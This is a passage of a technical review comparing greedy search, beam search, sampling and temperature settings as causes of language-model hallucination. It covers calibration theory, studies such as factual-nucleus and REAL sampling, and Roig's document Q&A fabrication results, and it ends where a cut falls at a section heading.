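The right answer is no more probable in the last row than in the second, but the wrong answers split the remaining probability, so none of them is more probable than the right one. Greedy search therefore does very well when a model's errors are spread over many wrong answers, and badly when they are concentrated on one.

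The total number of errors at an intermediate temperature need not fall between the totals for greedy search and ordinary sampling. In the original example, temperature 0.5 cuts the errors on easy questions to 3.5 and raises those on hard questions to 33.8. The total is about 37, compared with 40 for either method.

### Ranking answers and predicting a rate

An uncertainty score can rank answers very well by risk and still give the wrong overall error rate. In the original example, greedy search's answers have a probability of 0.8 on the easy questions, where they are all correct, and 0.7 on the hard ones, where they are all wrong. Every wrong answer is less probable than every correct one, so the AUROC is 1. But if these probabilities were the chances of being correct, we would expect 12 errors in each group, or 24 in total, rather than the actual 40.

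If the right answer to each hard question has a probability of 0.1 instead, greedy search gives the same 100 answers, 40 of them wrong. Each wrong answer now has a probability of 0.9, higher than that of any right answer, so the AUROC falls to 0.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. Predicting a rate requires calibrated scores, meaning that answers with a stated confidence of 70% are right 70% of the time. Calibration does not guarantee a low rate, however. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the extreme case of a model that is perfectly calibrated because it is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence.

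### Errors over many steps

Small error rates compound over a long answer. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right, and the steps are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. For 100 tokens with a 1% error rate, the chance that all are right is about 37%. This compounding is the best theoretical case for cutting off the improbable tail of the distribution. If 1% of the probability at each step lies on bad tail tokens, ancestral sampling has about a 63% chance of drawing at least one of them in 100 tokens.

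The share of error-free answers depends a good deal on whether errors at different steps are independent. Suppose that each of the 20 steps is wrong in 2% of answers. Then 60% of answers are error-free if no answer contains more than one error, compared with 98% if the errors always occur together.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) avoids the assumption by defining each step's error rate as the chance of going wrong when every earlier step was right, so multiplying the success rates is exact. The paper also lets the error rate grow with depth, by 0.1 percentage points per step with its chosen constants. Starting from a 2% error rate, this growth would lower the chance of 20 correct steps from 0.67 to 0.55. However, the paper estimates its rates from overall accuracy rather than measuring them at each step. Other theories include the decline in their assumptions. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking*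 (2025) proposes, partly for convenience, that the chance of a correct step falls exponentially with its position. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) gets exponential decay from an idealized assumption that it does not derive.

The product is also the chance that every step is right, which can differ from the chance that the final answer is right because a model can correct an earlier mistake. If a correct path has a 2% chance of going wrong at each step and a wrong path has a 10% chance of recovering, the chance of being on a correct path after 20 steps is 85%. With more steps, it levels off at 83% instead of falling to zero.

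Later steps can also build on a mistake. *THOR* (2026), a paper on questions that take several steps, uses the example of which university the author of *The Hobbit* attended. If the model picks the wrong author in the first step, it can correctly identify that person's university and still give the wrong answer. The model may have been unsure only at the first step, so averaging token entropy over the whole answer could hide that uncertainty.

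Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the usual calculation is too pessimistic because only a few "key" tokens carry most of the risk. They cite an estimate that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. Their formula is

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1 - e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1 - e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key and $e$ is the error rate of each kind. Concentrating the errors does not help by itself. If 9 tokens in 100 carry all the risk and the average error rate is still 1%, each key token has an error rate of 11%, and the chance of a fully correct text is 0.35, slightly lower than the 0.37 for evenly spread errors. The improvement has to come from their other assumption, that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. This is plausible for some tasks, but Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody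 has yet measured all the quantities in the formula on a single benchmark.

### Why calibrated models make errors

The discussion so far has taken the model's probabilities as given. A separate line of theory addresses why a trained model would put probability on false statements at all. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider arbitrary facts that no rule could predict, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday.

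Their argument starts from the share of facts in new text that the training data did not contain. A classic estimate of this share, from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the fraction of training facts that occur exactly once. A calibrated model has to give roughly this much probability to statements it has not seen, because real text contains them that often. But nothing in the training data indicates which unseen statements are true, and far more of them are false. Most of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99%,

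$$\text{hallucination rate} \geq \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents. With a million documents, the last term is 0.7 percentage points. If 20% of the facts occur once and false statements vastly outnumber true ones, a perfectly calibrated model would hallucinate at a rate of at least about 19%.

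The proof assumes that there are no prompts, that documents are independent, free of errors and contain at most one fact each, and that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true on average. It does not cover arithmetic, which follows learnable rules, or facts that the training data repeats many times. It also does not cover errors about a source in the prompt, because a program could in principle check the output against the source. So it has little bearing on the faithfulness errors that Xiao and Wang study.

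Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to prompts and to models that can say "I don't know". They turn the model into a classifier that calls an answer valid if its probability is above a threshold. Half of the test cases are valid answers and half are randomly chosen errors. They then prove that

$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c|\mathcal{V}_c|}{\min_c|\mathcal{E}_c|} - \delta$$

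Here $\text{err}$ is the share of wrong answers when sampling from the model's own probabilities, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The fraction is the number of valid answers to a prompt divided by the number of wrong ones. For a birthday, it is 2/364, since both the right date and "I don't know" are valid. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration at the threshold. In short, a model that can't distinguish valid answers from wrong ones will also generate wrong ones.

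The standard training objective, which rewards a model for giving high probability to real text, tends to keep $\delta$ small. If the answers above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, rescaling them would improve the training score, so training should already have done it. This argument applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is not inevitable. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is a poor model of ordinary text.

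### Why hallucinations persist after further training

Further training could teach a model to decline to answer more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that this has only partly worked because models are graded on tests that count only accuracy, which rewards guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

Their 2026 paper gives an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% incorrectly, because it declined to answer most of the rest, but it ranks below o4-mini when models are scored on accuracy alone.

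"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points makes guessing worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above $t$. If $t$ is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The paper concedes that real users rarely state such a threshold, so tests that leave it out are closer to normal use.

### Objections and what follows for decoding

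Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory with very simple language models trained on 10,000 statements about movies. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. When they made models miscalibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, hallucination fell by up to 40%. These changes are in the direction the theory predicts, but the strength of the relationship varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns advise against using the bound to calculate a hallucination rate.

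The bound also does not explain some of the best-known hallucinations. Models have often invented references to books and articles, although real references usually appear many times in the training data. Kalai and colleagues reasonably attribute such errors to models that represent the facts poorly, so rare facts explain only some hallucinations.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, object that calibration is not the essential condition. In the same framework, they prove that a model producing statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. They also note that the framework has no real notion of truth, because it defines a fact as any statement that can occur in the source of the training data and a hallucination as any other statement.

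The bounds of Kalai and his co-authors apply to sampling from the model's own probabilities. Greedy search or a low temperature produces a different distribution, which is usually far from calibrated. The term $\delta$ is then large, so the bounds allow a low error rate but don't guarantee one.

Suppose a calibrated model is asked for the birthdays of 100 people who are not in its training data. For each person, it says "I don't know" with a probability of 0.6 and spreads the other 0.4 evenly over 365 dates. Sampling produces about 40 false birthdays. Greedy search produces none, because "I don't know" is always the most probable answer. Now suppose "I don't know" has a probability of only 0.05. It is still far more probable than any single date, but greedy search chooses one token at a time. If dates start with the month, each month has a probability of about 0.08, so greedy search picks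 a month, completes a date, and is wrong for nearly all 100 people, compared with about 95 under sampling.

A decoding method can't do better by choosing a different date, since any date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. It can only help by making the model decline more often. Sampling can be useful for this because it shows when a model's answers disagree. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers were inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%.

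In the 100-question example, requiring two samples to agree similarly leaves 42 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 36 refusals, instead of 60 right and 40 wrong. Most of the remaining errors are on the hard questions, where the model's most likely answer is wrong and often comes up twice. Greedy search would always produce the same answer both times, so the check wouldn't catch any errors.

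## Experiments comparing greedy search, beam search and sampling

In theory, greedy search can cause more or fewer hallucinations than sampling, depending on where a model's errors lie. Several groups of researchers have tested this by keeping the model and prompts the same and changing only the decoding method. Greedy search and beam search usually led to fewer hallucinations than sampling, but there are clear exceptions.

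### The largest comparison

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested 37 open-weight models from the OPT, Llama, OLMo, Phi and Gemma families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. The set included both base models and versions trained to follow instructions. Each model generated responses with greedy search, beam search with a width of 3, ancestral sampling, top-k sampling (k = 40) and top-p sampling (p = 0.95).

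The prompts came from two datasets. TruthfulQA tests factuality with 817 questions that can lead people to repeat common misconceptions. FaithDial tests faithfulness to a passage.

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that mode-seeking methods hallucinate less than sampling, especially when the model has a source text. They tested whether the decoding method affected each of nine automatic measures on both datasets. The effect was significant in 17 of the 18 tests (p < 0.001). The exception was the consistency score from UniEval, a trained evaluation model, on TruthfulQA (p = 0.207).

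The TruthfulQA result is a little surprising, because questions with one popular wrong answer are where greedy search should do worst.

The paper doesn't report how large the effect is. It presents the scores as box plots, without a table of hallucination rates for each decoding method. A very small difference can produce a p-value near zero if it is consistent enough.

A small p-value also doesn't show which method did better. On FaithDial, two measures with significant results, BertScore and K-BertScore, did not follow the trend in favor of mode-seeking methods. BertScore compares the meaning of a reply with a reference reply, and K-BertScore compares it with the source passage. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that repetitive output from weaker models may explain these exceptions. The claim that the effect is strongest with a source text is therefore hard to check, since the measure that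 showed no effect was on TruthfulQA but the two exceptions to the trend were on FaithDial.

### How far to trust the measures

In the same paper, Kulkarni and colleagues checked six of the measures against labelled responses from BEGIN and HaluEval. They found that most of the measures agree poorly with human judgments, which is a reason for caution about the paper's own result. The table gives the average, lowest and highest values over five sets of responses.

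| Measure | Average agreement | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judge | 0.74 | 0.66–0.84 |
| Ensemble of the other five | 0.72 | 0.42–0.96 |
| Q2, which generates questions from the reply and compares answers | 0.68 | 0.54–0.82 |
| Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue | 0.67 | 0.49–0.83 |
| K-BertScore | 0.65 | 0.43–0.83 |
| UniEval consistency | 0.50 | 0.36–0.65 |

The judge and Critic are measured by F1 and the others by area under a precision-recall curve, so small differences between rows don't mean much. Random guessing would score between 0.50 and 0.56, and the consistency score was no better than that on average. On one set, it labelled 2,949 of 2,950 responses as hallucinated. Its null result on TruthfulQA is therefore very weak evidence that decoding had no effect there.

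The measures also agreed poorly with each other. On the BEGIN responses, the consistency score even had a moderate negative correlation with the judge.

The judge is the most reliable of the six, and it did detect an effect of decoding on both datasets. Random mistakes by a judge would normally hide a real effect rather than create a false one. For example, if a judge wrongly flags 20% of good answers and misses 20% of hallucinated ones, a true difference of 10 percentage points between two decoding methods will appear as 6 points.

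Mistakes that depend on the style of an answer are a bigger problem, because decoding also changes style. The judge, which was actually the smaller GPT-4o mini, sorted each response into one of five categories. Kulkarni and colleagues counted two of these as hallucinations, one for responses that contradict the reference and one for responses that are consistent with the reference but add to it. A TruthfulQA answer with an extra true detail could therefore count as a hallucination. If sampling produces more of these details, its measured hallucination rate will be too high.

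*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) found that replies from beam search and from nucleus sampling with a low *p* had about the same word overlap with human replies. The nucleus samples overlapped less with the source passage, which the paper interprets as more hallucination. This is plausible, but a faithful paraphrase would also overlap less with the passage than a copied sentence would.

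### Exceptions

*The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) reports mixed results, although Kulkarni and colleagues cite it when they describe the advantage of mode-seeking methods as well established. The study tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 questions in five subjects, with a beam width of 5, top-k at 20 and top-p at 0.5. The table gives the percentage of responses with at least one hallucination.

| Subject | Greedy | Beam | Top-k | Top-p |
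|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 69.1 | 73.1 | 76.3 | 79.7 |
| Finance | 69.4 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 63.4 |
| Science | 49.3 | 47.0 | 50.2 | 50.2 |
| Education | 71.5 | 63.4 | 64.0 | 61.5 |
| Open domain | 77.4 | 73.8 | 72.3 | 74.9 |
| Mean | 67.3 | 63.4 | 64.4 | 65.9 |

Greedy search was clearly the best method in biomedicine, but it was the worst in finance, education and open-domain questions, and the worst on average. Beam search had the lowest average hallucination rate. In the same study, ChatGPT hallucinated in 53.4% of its education responses with greedy search and 47.2% with top-p sampling, while in most other subjects the two methods were within one percentage point of each other.

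*The Dawn After the Dark* explains this by saying that sampling does more harm in professional subjects and greedy search in open-ended ones. The explanation fits the numbers poorly. Greedy search did worse in finance, which is a professional subject. In science, which the paper gives as an example of a professional subject, greedy search and top-p differed by only one point. If the questions were split evenly, there were about 200 per subject, so gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance.

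Shi and colleagues also used FActScore to score biographies written by Llama 2 7B Chat. Beam search scored highest, with 47.8% of claims supported, but greedy search scored 44.7%, about the same as top-p sampling at 44.8%. Another sampling method, which cuts off tokens below an entropy-dependent threshold, scored 46.8%. Shi and colleagues conclude that deterministic methods tend to hallucinate less, but in this test the advantage was specific to beam search and some newer deterministic methods.

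This may be because beam search, unlike greedy search, can drop a partial answer that started well but continues badly.

The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) lists greedy search and beam search among the causes of hallucination. One of its reasons is that an early mistake affects every later token, but this is also true of sampling, so it doesn't count against greedy search in particular. The survey argues more convincingly that low temperatures reinforce whatever associations the model learned in training, including false ones.

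### Factuality and repetition

An older study, *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022), found a much larger effect. The researchers had base models continue 16,000 sentences, half of them true and half false. They measured factuality by the share of named entities in each continuation, such as people, places and dates, that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article.

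When prompted with true sentences, the largest model, with 530 billion parameters, had an error rate of 33.3% with top-p sampling (p = 0.9) and 20.9% with greedy search. For the smallest model, with 126 million parameters, the rates were 63.7% and 48.6%. Greedy search also had a lower error rate at the three sizes in between.

Lee and colleagues argue that a single randomly chosen word can make a sentence false, for example by making a person's year of birth wrong by one. Greedy search avoids this kind of error but not errors in what the model has learned. With greedy search, the largest model attributed the novel *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, who writes similar books, instead of Nicholas Sparks.

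The entity measure is only a proxy, since a true statement can mention a person who isn't in the article. On 200 continuations, its correlation with factuality labels from one of the authors was −0.77 (negative because a high error rate means low factuality). Its correlation with the majority vote of three annotators was weaker, at −0.46.

Greedy search also produced more repetitive text, which makes a low error rate less useful. About 16% of the largest model's greedy continuations ended in a loop, compared with 0.1% of the nucleus samples. For example, after a sentence about lung cancer, the model kept repeating the same statistic about new diagnoses.

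To get some of the benefit of greedy search without the loops, Lee and colleagues proposed factual-nucleus sampling. They reasoned that almost any word can start a sentence without making it false, but that fewer words are safe once the sentence has a subject and a verb. Their method therefore lowers *p* as each sentence proceeds:

$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p \times \lambda^{t-1}\}$$

Here $t$ is the position of the token in the sentence, $\lambda$ sets how fast *p* falls, and $\omega$ is its minimum. With $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$, the value is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.35 for the tenth. It reaches the minimum of 0.3 at the twelfth token and returns to 0.9 when a new sentence begins.

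The table gives results for a 1.3-billion-parameter model prompted with true sentences. Diversity is the share of four-word sequences that are distinct across ten continuations of the same prompt.

| Decoding method | Entity errors | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, minimum 0.7 | 46.2% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
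| Factual-nucleus, minimum 0.3 | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |

With the lower minimum, factual-nucleus sampling removed most of the gap in errors between top-p and greedy search, with far less repetition than greedy search. (The diversity of greedy search is low by construction, because its ten continuations are identical.)

Using a smaller constant *p* would also reduce errors, so Lee and colleagues compared their method with constant values from 0.3 to 0.9. Their method made fewer errors at the same level of diversity, which supports the idea that where the randomness occurs matters, as well as how much there is.

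### REAL sampling

A word's position in a sentence is a rough guide to the risk of hallucination. A model's next-word distribution may have high entropy because the model hasn't learned the name of a film's screenwriter, or because many words could start a sentence. The entropy can be the same in both cases, but only the first carries a risk of factual error.

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *REAL Sampling*, try to tell the two apart by comparing models of different sizes. If larger models are more certain about the next token, the uncertainty of the smaller ones probably reflects missing knowledge. If models of every size are equally uncertain, there are probably many good ways to continue. The method works as follows:

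1. Seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, read the same text. At each position, the researchers record the entropy of every model's next-token probabilities.
2. They fit a curve to show how the entropy falls with model size. The level at which the curve flattens out is an estimate of the entropy that an infinitely large model would have.
3. They train a small model with 70 million parameters to predict the curve from the preceding text. During generation, only this small model has to run alongside the main one.
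4. The hazard at each step is the main model's predicted entropy minus the estimate for the infinitely large model. Chang and colleagues call this the residual entropy.
5. The method then sets the threshold for nucleus sampling:

$$p = e^{-(H_{\text{model}} - H_{\infty})/T}$$

The constant $T$ is separate from the sampling temperature, and a higher value allows more diversity. Suppose the model's entropy is 2.0 nats at both the screenwriter's name and the start of a sentence, while the infinitely large model's entropy would be 0.5 nats at the name and 1.9 nats at the start of the sentence. With $T = 1$, *p* is 0.22 for the name and 0.90 for the start of the sentence.

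Chang and colleagues prove that with $T = 1$ the threshold excludes every false token, but only under the strong assumptions that the residual entropy is exact, the model's most probable tokens are all factual, and their relative probabilities are right. If the top token is false, lowering *p* makes the model more likely to pick it. The guarantee also weakens as $T$ rises. If the factual tokens have a total probability of 0.5, the proof with $T = 2$ only ensures that *p* is at most 0.71, which could allow some false tokens.

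The researchers tested REAL sampling with Pythia 6.9B on the prompts from Lee and colleagues. By the automatic measures, it produced more factual text than top-p at the same level of diversity, and did better than the other methods that only cut off improbable tokens. Results improved further when it was combined with contrastive decoding, which favors tokens to which a large model assigns a much higher probability than a small one does. The combination produced more factual text than greedy search and more diverse text than top-p at 0.5.

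Human ratings were less clear. Two workers rated continuations of each of 100 prompts, at settings that gave the methods similar diversity.

| Comparison | Factuality: win / tie / loss (%) | Overall: win / tie / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| REAL against top-p | 26 / 53.5 / 20.5 | 29.5 / 53.5 / 17 |
| Contrastive against top-p | 31 / 49.5 / 19.5 | 34.5 / 46 / 19.5 |
| REAL against contrastive | 22.5 / 46.5 / 31 | 25.5 / 49 / 25.5 |
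| Both combined against top-p | 35.5 / 43 / 21.5 | 38 / 44 / 18 |

REAL sampling alone was significantly better than top-p overall, but not on factuality. It also lost to contrastive decoding on factuality more often than it won. Only REAL sampling combined with contrastive decoding was significantly more factual than top-p. The two workers' factuality ratings correlated at 0.37, so the test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

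On short stories, where factuality matters less, REAL sampling had a lower repetition score than top-p (4.6 against 7.5) and slightly lower diversity (18.0 against 18.6). It made generation about 11% slower.

The comparison with an infinitely large model seems to help. When the researchers removed that estimate and lowered *p* whenever the predicted entropy was high, the results got worse. The small model also worked with two models outside the Pythia family, OPT 6.7B and OpenLLaMA2 7B. However, residual entropy added little to hallucination detection, raising the average score from 0.444 to 0.454 when combined with perplexity.

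### Image descriptions

Models that describe images allow a more direct test, because a program can check the objects in a description against a list of those in the picture. In *MetaToken*, Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk (2024) had two such models describe 5,000 photographs, once with nucleus sampling and once with beam search.

| Model and method | Objects per description | Share invented |
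|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, nucleus | 5.6 | 10.4% |
| InstructBLIP, beam | 5.1 | 7.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl, nucleus | 6.9 | 30.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl, beam | 6.7 | 25.3% |

Beam search produced fewer invented objects with both models, possibly in part because it mentions fewer objects. For InstructBLIP, invented objects per description fell from about 0.6 to 0.4, but real ones also fell, from about 5.0 to 4.7. For mPLUG-Owl, invented objects fell from about 2.1 to 1.7, while real ones rose slightly.

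The decoding method also changed how well entropy identified invented objects. A simple classifier that used only the entropy at the start of each object's name had an AUROC of 0.65 with nucleus sampling and 0.71 with beam search for InstructBLIP. For mPLUG-Owl, the values were 0.66 and 0.73. Fieback and colleagues found that entropy was generally higher in the sampled descriptions, so the values for real and invented objects overlapped more. The AUROC for log-probability did not improve with beam search. It fell from 0.74 to 0.71 for InstructBLIP and stayed at 0.72 for mPLUG-Owl.

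In these two models, then, beam search both reduced hallucinations and made entropy a better warning sign.

More recent results with images show smaller differences. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) tested the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and found a hallucination rate of 34% with greedy search. Two sampling methods that discard tokens below a probability cutoff had rates of 35% and 38%.

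*Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, on one test, the unmodified model's accuracy was slightly higher with nucleus sampling (32.3%) than with greedy search (30.3%) or beam search (29.7%). The sampling temperature (0.5) and top-p (0.7) were low, so the model would usually have picked the same tokens as under greedy search.

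### Larger and newer models

These experiments hold the model and prompts fixed, so a reliable difference in hallucination rates must come from the decoding method. This is good evidence of cause and effect in the models tested, but the effect could differ in other models.

There is some evidence that the choice of decoding method matters less as models improve. Shi and colleagues measured how much accuracy on grade-school math problems varied across 14 decoding methods. For the base versions of Llama 2, the standard deviation fell from 23% of the mean at 7 billion parameters to 12% at 70 billion. For the chat versions, it fell from 6% to 2%. If hallucination follows the same pattern, decoding should matter little for a large model with extensive further training.

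But math accuracy differs from hallucination, and the results of Lee and colleagues suggest the opposite. The gap in entity errors between top-p and greedy search was 15 percentage points for their smallest model and still 12 points for their largest, which had over 4,000 times as many parameters. These were base models, so the results don't show how further training would affect the gap.

None of these experiments included a current frontier model such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and outside researchers can't repeat them on models with fixed decoding settings.

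## Experiments that vary temperature

Researchers can change the randomness of a model's output gradually by adjusting the temperature, rather than switching between greedy search and one form of sampling. At a temperature of 0, the softmax formula would divide by zero, so most software uses greedy search instead.

With a few exceptions, experiments have found that temperatures between 0 and 1 have little effect on how often models hallucinate. At a temperature of 0, some models also get stuck repeating themselves and never finish the answer.

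### The largest experiment

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026), of the company Kamiwaza AI, tested 35 open-weight models with 1 billion to 480 billion parameters. To avoid human labels and model judges, Roig used templates to turn a database of synthetic facts into documents, so a program can check every answer against the database.

Some questions ask for a fact from a single document. Others require the model to combine several documents, for example to count or add something up. Trap questions ask about entities that appear in none of the documents or details that a particular document leaves out. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions for which the model makes up an answer instead of saying the information is missing.

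Each model answered the questions eight times at each of the temperatures 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. All 35 models received about 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 also received 128,000, and 11 also received 200,000. Some models ran on more than one type of hardware, which gives 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. The table shows how often temperature 0 gave the best result and how often a higher temperature did.

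| Measure | Temperature 0 best | A higher temperature best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 (60%) | 36 (40%) |
| Accuracy on single-document and trap questions | 49 (54%) | 41 (46%) |
| Accuracy on single-document questions | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
| Fabrication rate (lowest is best) | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
| Accuracy on questions across documents | 51 (57%) | 39 (43%) |

Temperature usually had very little effect on overall accuracy. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the median difference between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 percentage points, compared with 73 points between the best and worst models. A few models were more sensitive to temperature, such as Llama 3.2 3B (8.8 points) and Llama 3.1 405B (7.9 points). With 200,000 tokens, most of the differences between temperatures were below 2 points.

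The 2 points are the difference in accuracy between the best and worst temperatures. Later in the paper, Roig describes them as the median accuracy advantage of temperature 0, but temperature 0 is sometimes the worst, so its typical advantage must be smaller.

Fabrication rates also varied far more between models than between temperatures. With the shortest documents, each model's lowest rate at any temperature ranged from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 78% for Granite 4.0 H Tiny, with a median of about 25%. With the longest documents, no model had a rate below 10%.

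### Does a temperature of 0 increase fabrication?

In Roig's experiment, a temperature above 0 had the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of the 90 combinations (53%). Roig argues from this that setting the temperature to 0 can increase hallucination for most models. The conclusion doesn't follow, because three of the four temperatures were above 0. If temperature had no effect, one of those three would have the lowest rate in about 75% of the combinations (67 or 68).

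The results also don't show that temperature 0 reduces fabrication. Eight runs at temperature 0 produce nearly the same answers, so averaging them removes little of the noise, while averaging eight random runs removes more. The result for temperature 0 is therefore likely to be noisier than the other three, which makes it more likely to come out best and also more likely to come out worst. If temperature had no effect and the other three results had no noise at all, temperature 0 would be best half the time rather than a quarter. Chance alone would therefore give the higher temperatures between 50% and 75% of the wins, and 53% is within this range.

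Overall accuracy was better at the higher temperatures only 40% of the time, which is below the range. This suggests that temperature 0 is slightly more accurate, but the evidence is modest because many models appear more than once in the 90 combinations.

The number of wins also says nothing about the size of the differences. For seven models, Roig reports the fabrication rate at temperature 0 on two types of hardware, as well as the lowest rate at any temperature. These are the percentages with 32,000 tokens of documents:

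| Model | Temperature 0, NVIDIA | Temperature 0, AMD | Lowest at any temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 5.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| GLM 4.6 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 14.9 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 22.8 | 20.2 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3 235B, compressed | 25.3 | 24.3 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.9 | 28.6 | 26.5 |

Choosing the ideal temperature would have lowered the fabrication rate by an average of 0.7 percentage points, and by 2.1 at most, compared with the better of the two results at temperature 0. This probably overstates the benefit, because the lowest of many noisy measurements is partly luck. When Roig ran Qwen3 235B at temperature 0 on two servers with the same NVIDIA hardware, the rates were 24.0% and 21.6%, a larger difference than any of the gains from changing the temperature.

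Choosing a temperature for its accuracy also keeps the fabrication rate close to its lowest value. For 14 of the 35 models, the settings with the best overall accuracy had the lowest fabrication rate. The median difference between the fabrication rate at the most accurate settings and the lowest rate was 0.2 points, and the largest was 3.5 points, for Llama 3.1 70B.

Fabrication rose with temperature in at least one model, DeepSeek V3.1. Its rate went from 6.4% to 8.4% on NVIDIA hardware with the shortest documents, and from 7.7% at temperature 0 to 9.8% at temperature 1 on AMD hardware with 128,000 tokens. So the best temperature may depend on the model, but the experiment gives no good reason to think that temperature 0 generally makes fabrication worse.

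### Endless answers

Roig's evidence against temperature 0 is much stronger on a different problem, repetition. With long documents, some models started repeating themselves and didn't stop until they reached the maximum length. The table gives the percentage of answers in which this happened.

| Model | Document tokens | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 14.05 | 10.64 | 6.34 | 2.05 |
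| Qwen3 4B | 200,000 | 13.29 | 12.41 | 11.10 | 8.44 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 128,000 | 5.07 | 4.02 | 2.21 | 0.33 |
| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 | 4.64 | 3.79 | 2.15 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32,000 | 3.23 | 1.65 | 1.18 | 0.20 |
| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 | 2.59 | 1.57 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

Eight of the ten most affected models had fewer endless answers at each higher temperature. The other two also had fewer at temperature 1 than at 0, but the decline was not steady. This consistency makes the result far more convincing than the small differences in fabrication.

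The cause is probably the feedback effect that Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2, in which a phrase becomes more probable each time the model repeats it. Greedy search cannot escape such a loop. Sampling will eventually select a different token, which can break the pattern before it becomes too strong.

GLM 4.7 had the largest ratio in the study, with 48 times as many endless answers at temperature 0 as at temperature 1, but its rate fell only from 2.6% of answers to almost none. Qwen3 4B had 1.6 times as many at temperature 0, and its rate fell further, by nearly 5 percentage points. With 32,000 tokens of documents, most models had almost no endless answers at any temperature. Roig identifies endless answers only by their length, so a sensible answer that was too long would also count.

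Even a low rate of endless answers can matter to a business. When GLM 4.7 was given 128,000 tokens of documents at temperature 0, 0.29% of its answers were endless. Roig estimates that at this rate, a company with 1,000 users who each ask ten questions a day would get about 640 failed answers a month.

Models that write out long reasoning before they answer can also get stuck in loops. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several open-weight reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics competition, and all of them looped at low temperatures. Under greedy search, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, although the larger model whose outputs it learned from hardly looped. The paper attributes the loops partly to small errors that recur at related points in the reasoning and are amplified by greedy search.

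Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the small models' answers were still much longer than the larger model's. This suggests that randomness helps a model get out of a loop without correcting the errors that led to it. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, to avoid loops and encourage the models to explore different lines of reasoning.

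Endless answers can distort a comparison of hallucination rates, even though they are not in themselves hallucinations. If a benchmark counts unfinished answers as wrong, temperature 0 will look worse than it is at avoiding false statements. Leaving them out may make it look better than it is, because the questions that cause loops could also be the hard ones. For Llama 3.1 8B with 128,000 tokens, this choice affects 14% of the answers, which is much more than the usual effect of temperature on accuracy.

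### Other tests with little or no effect

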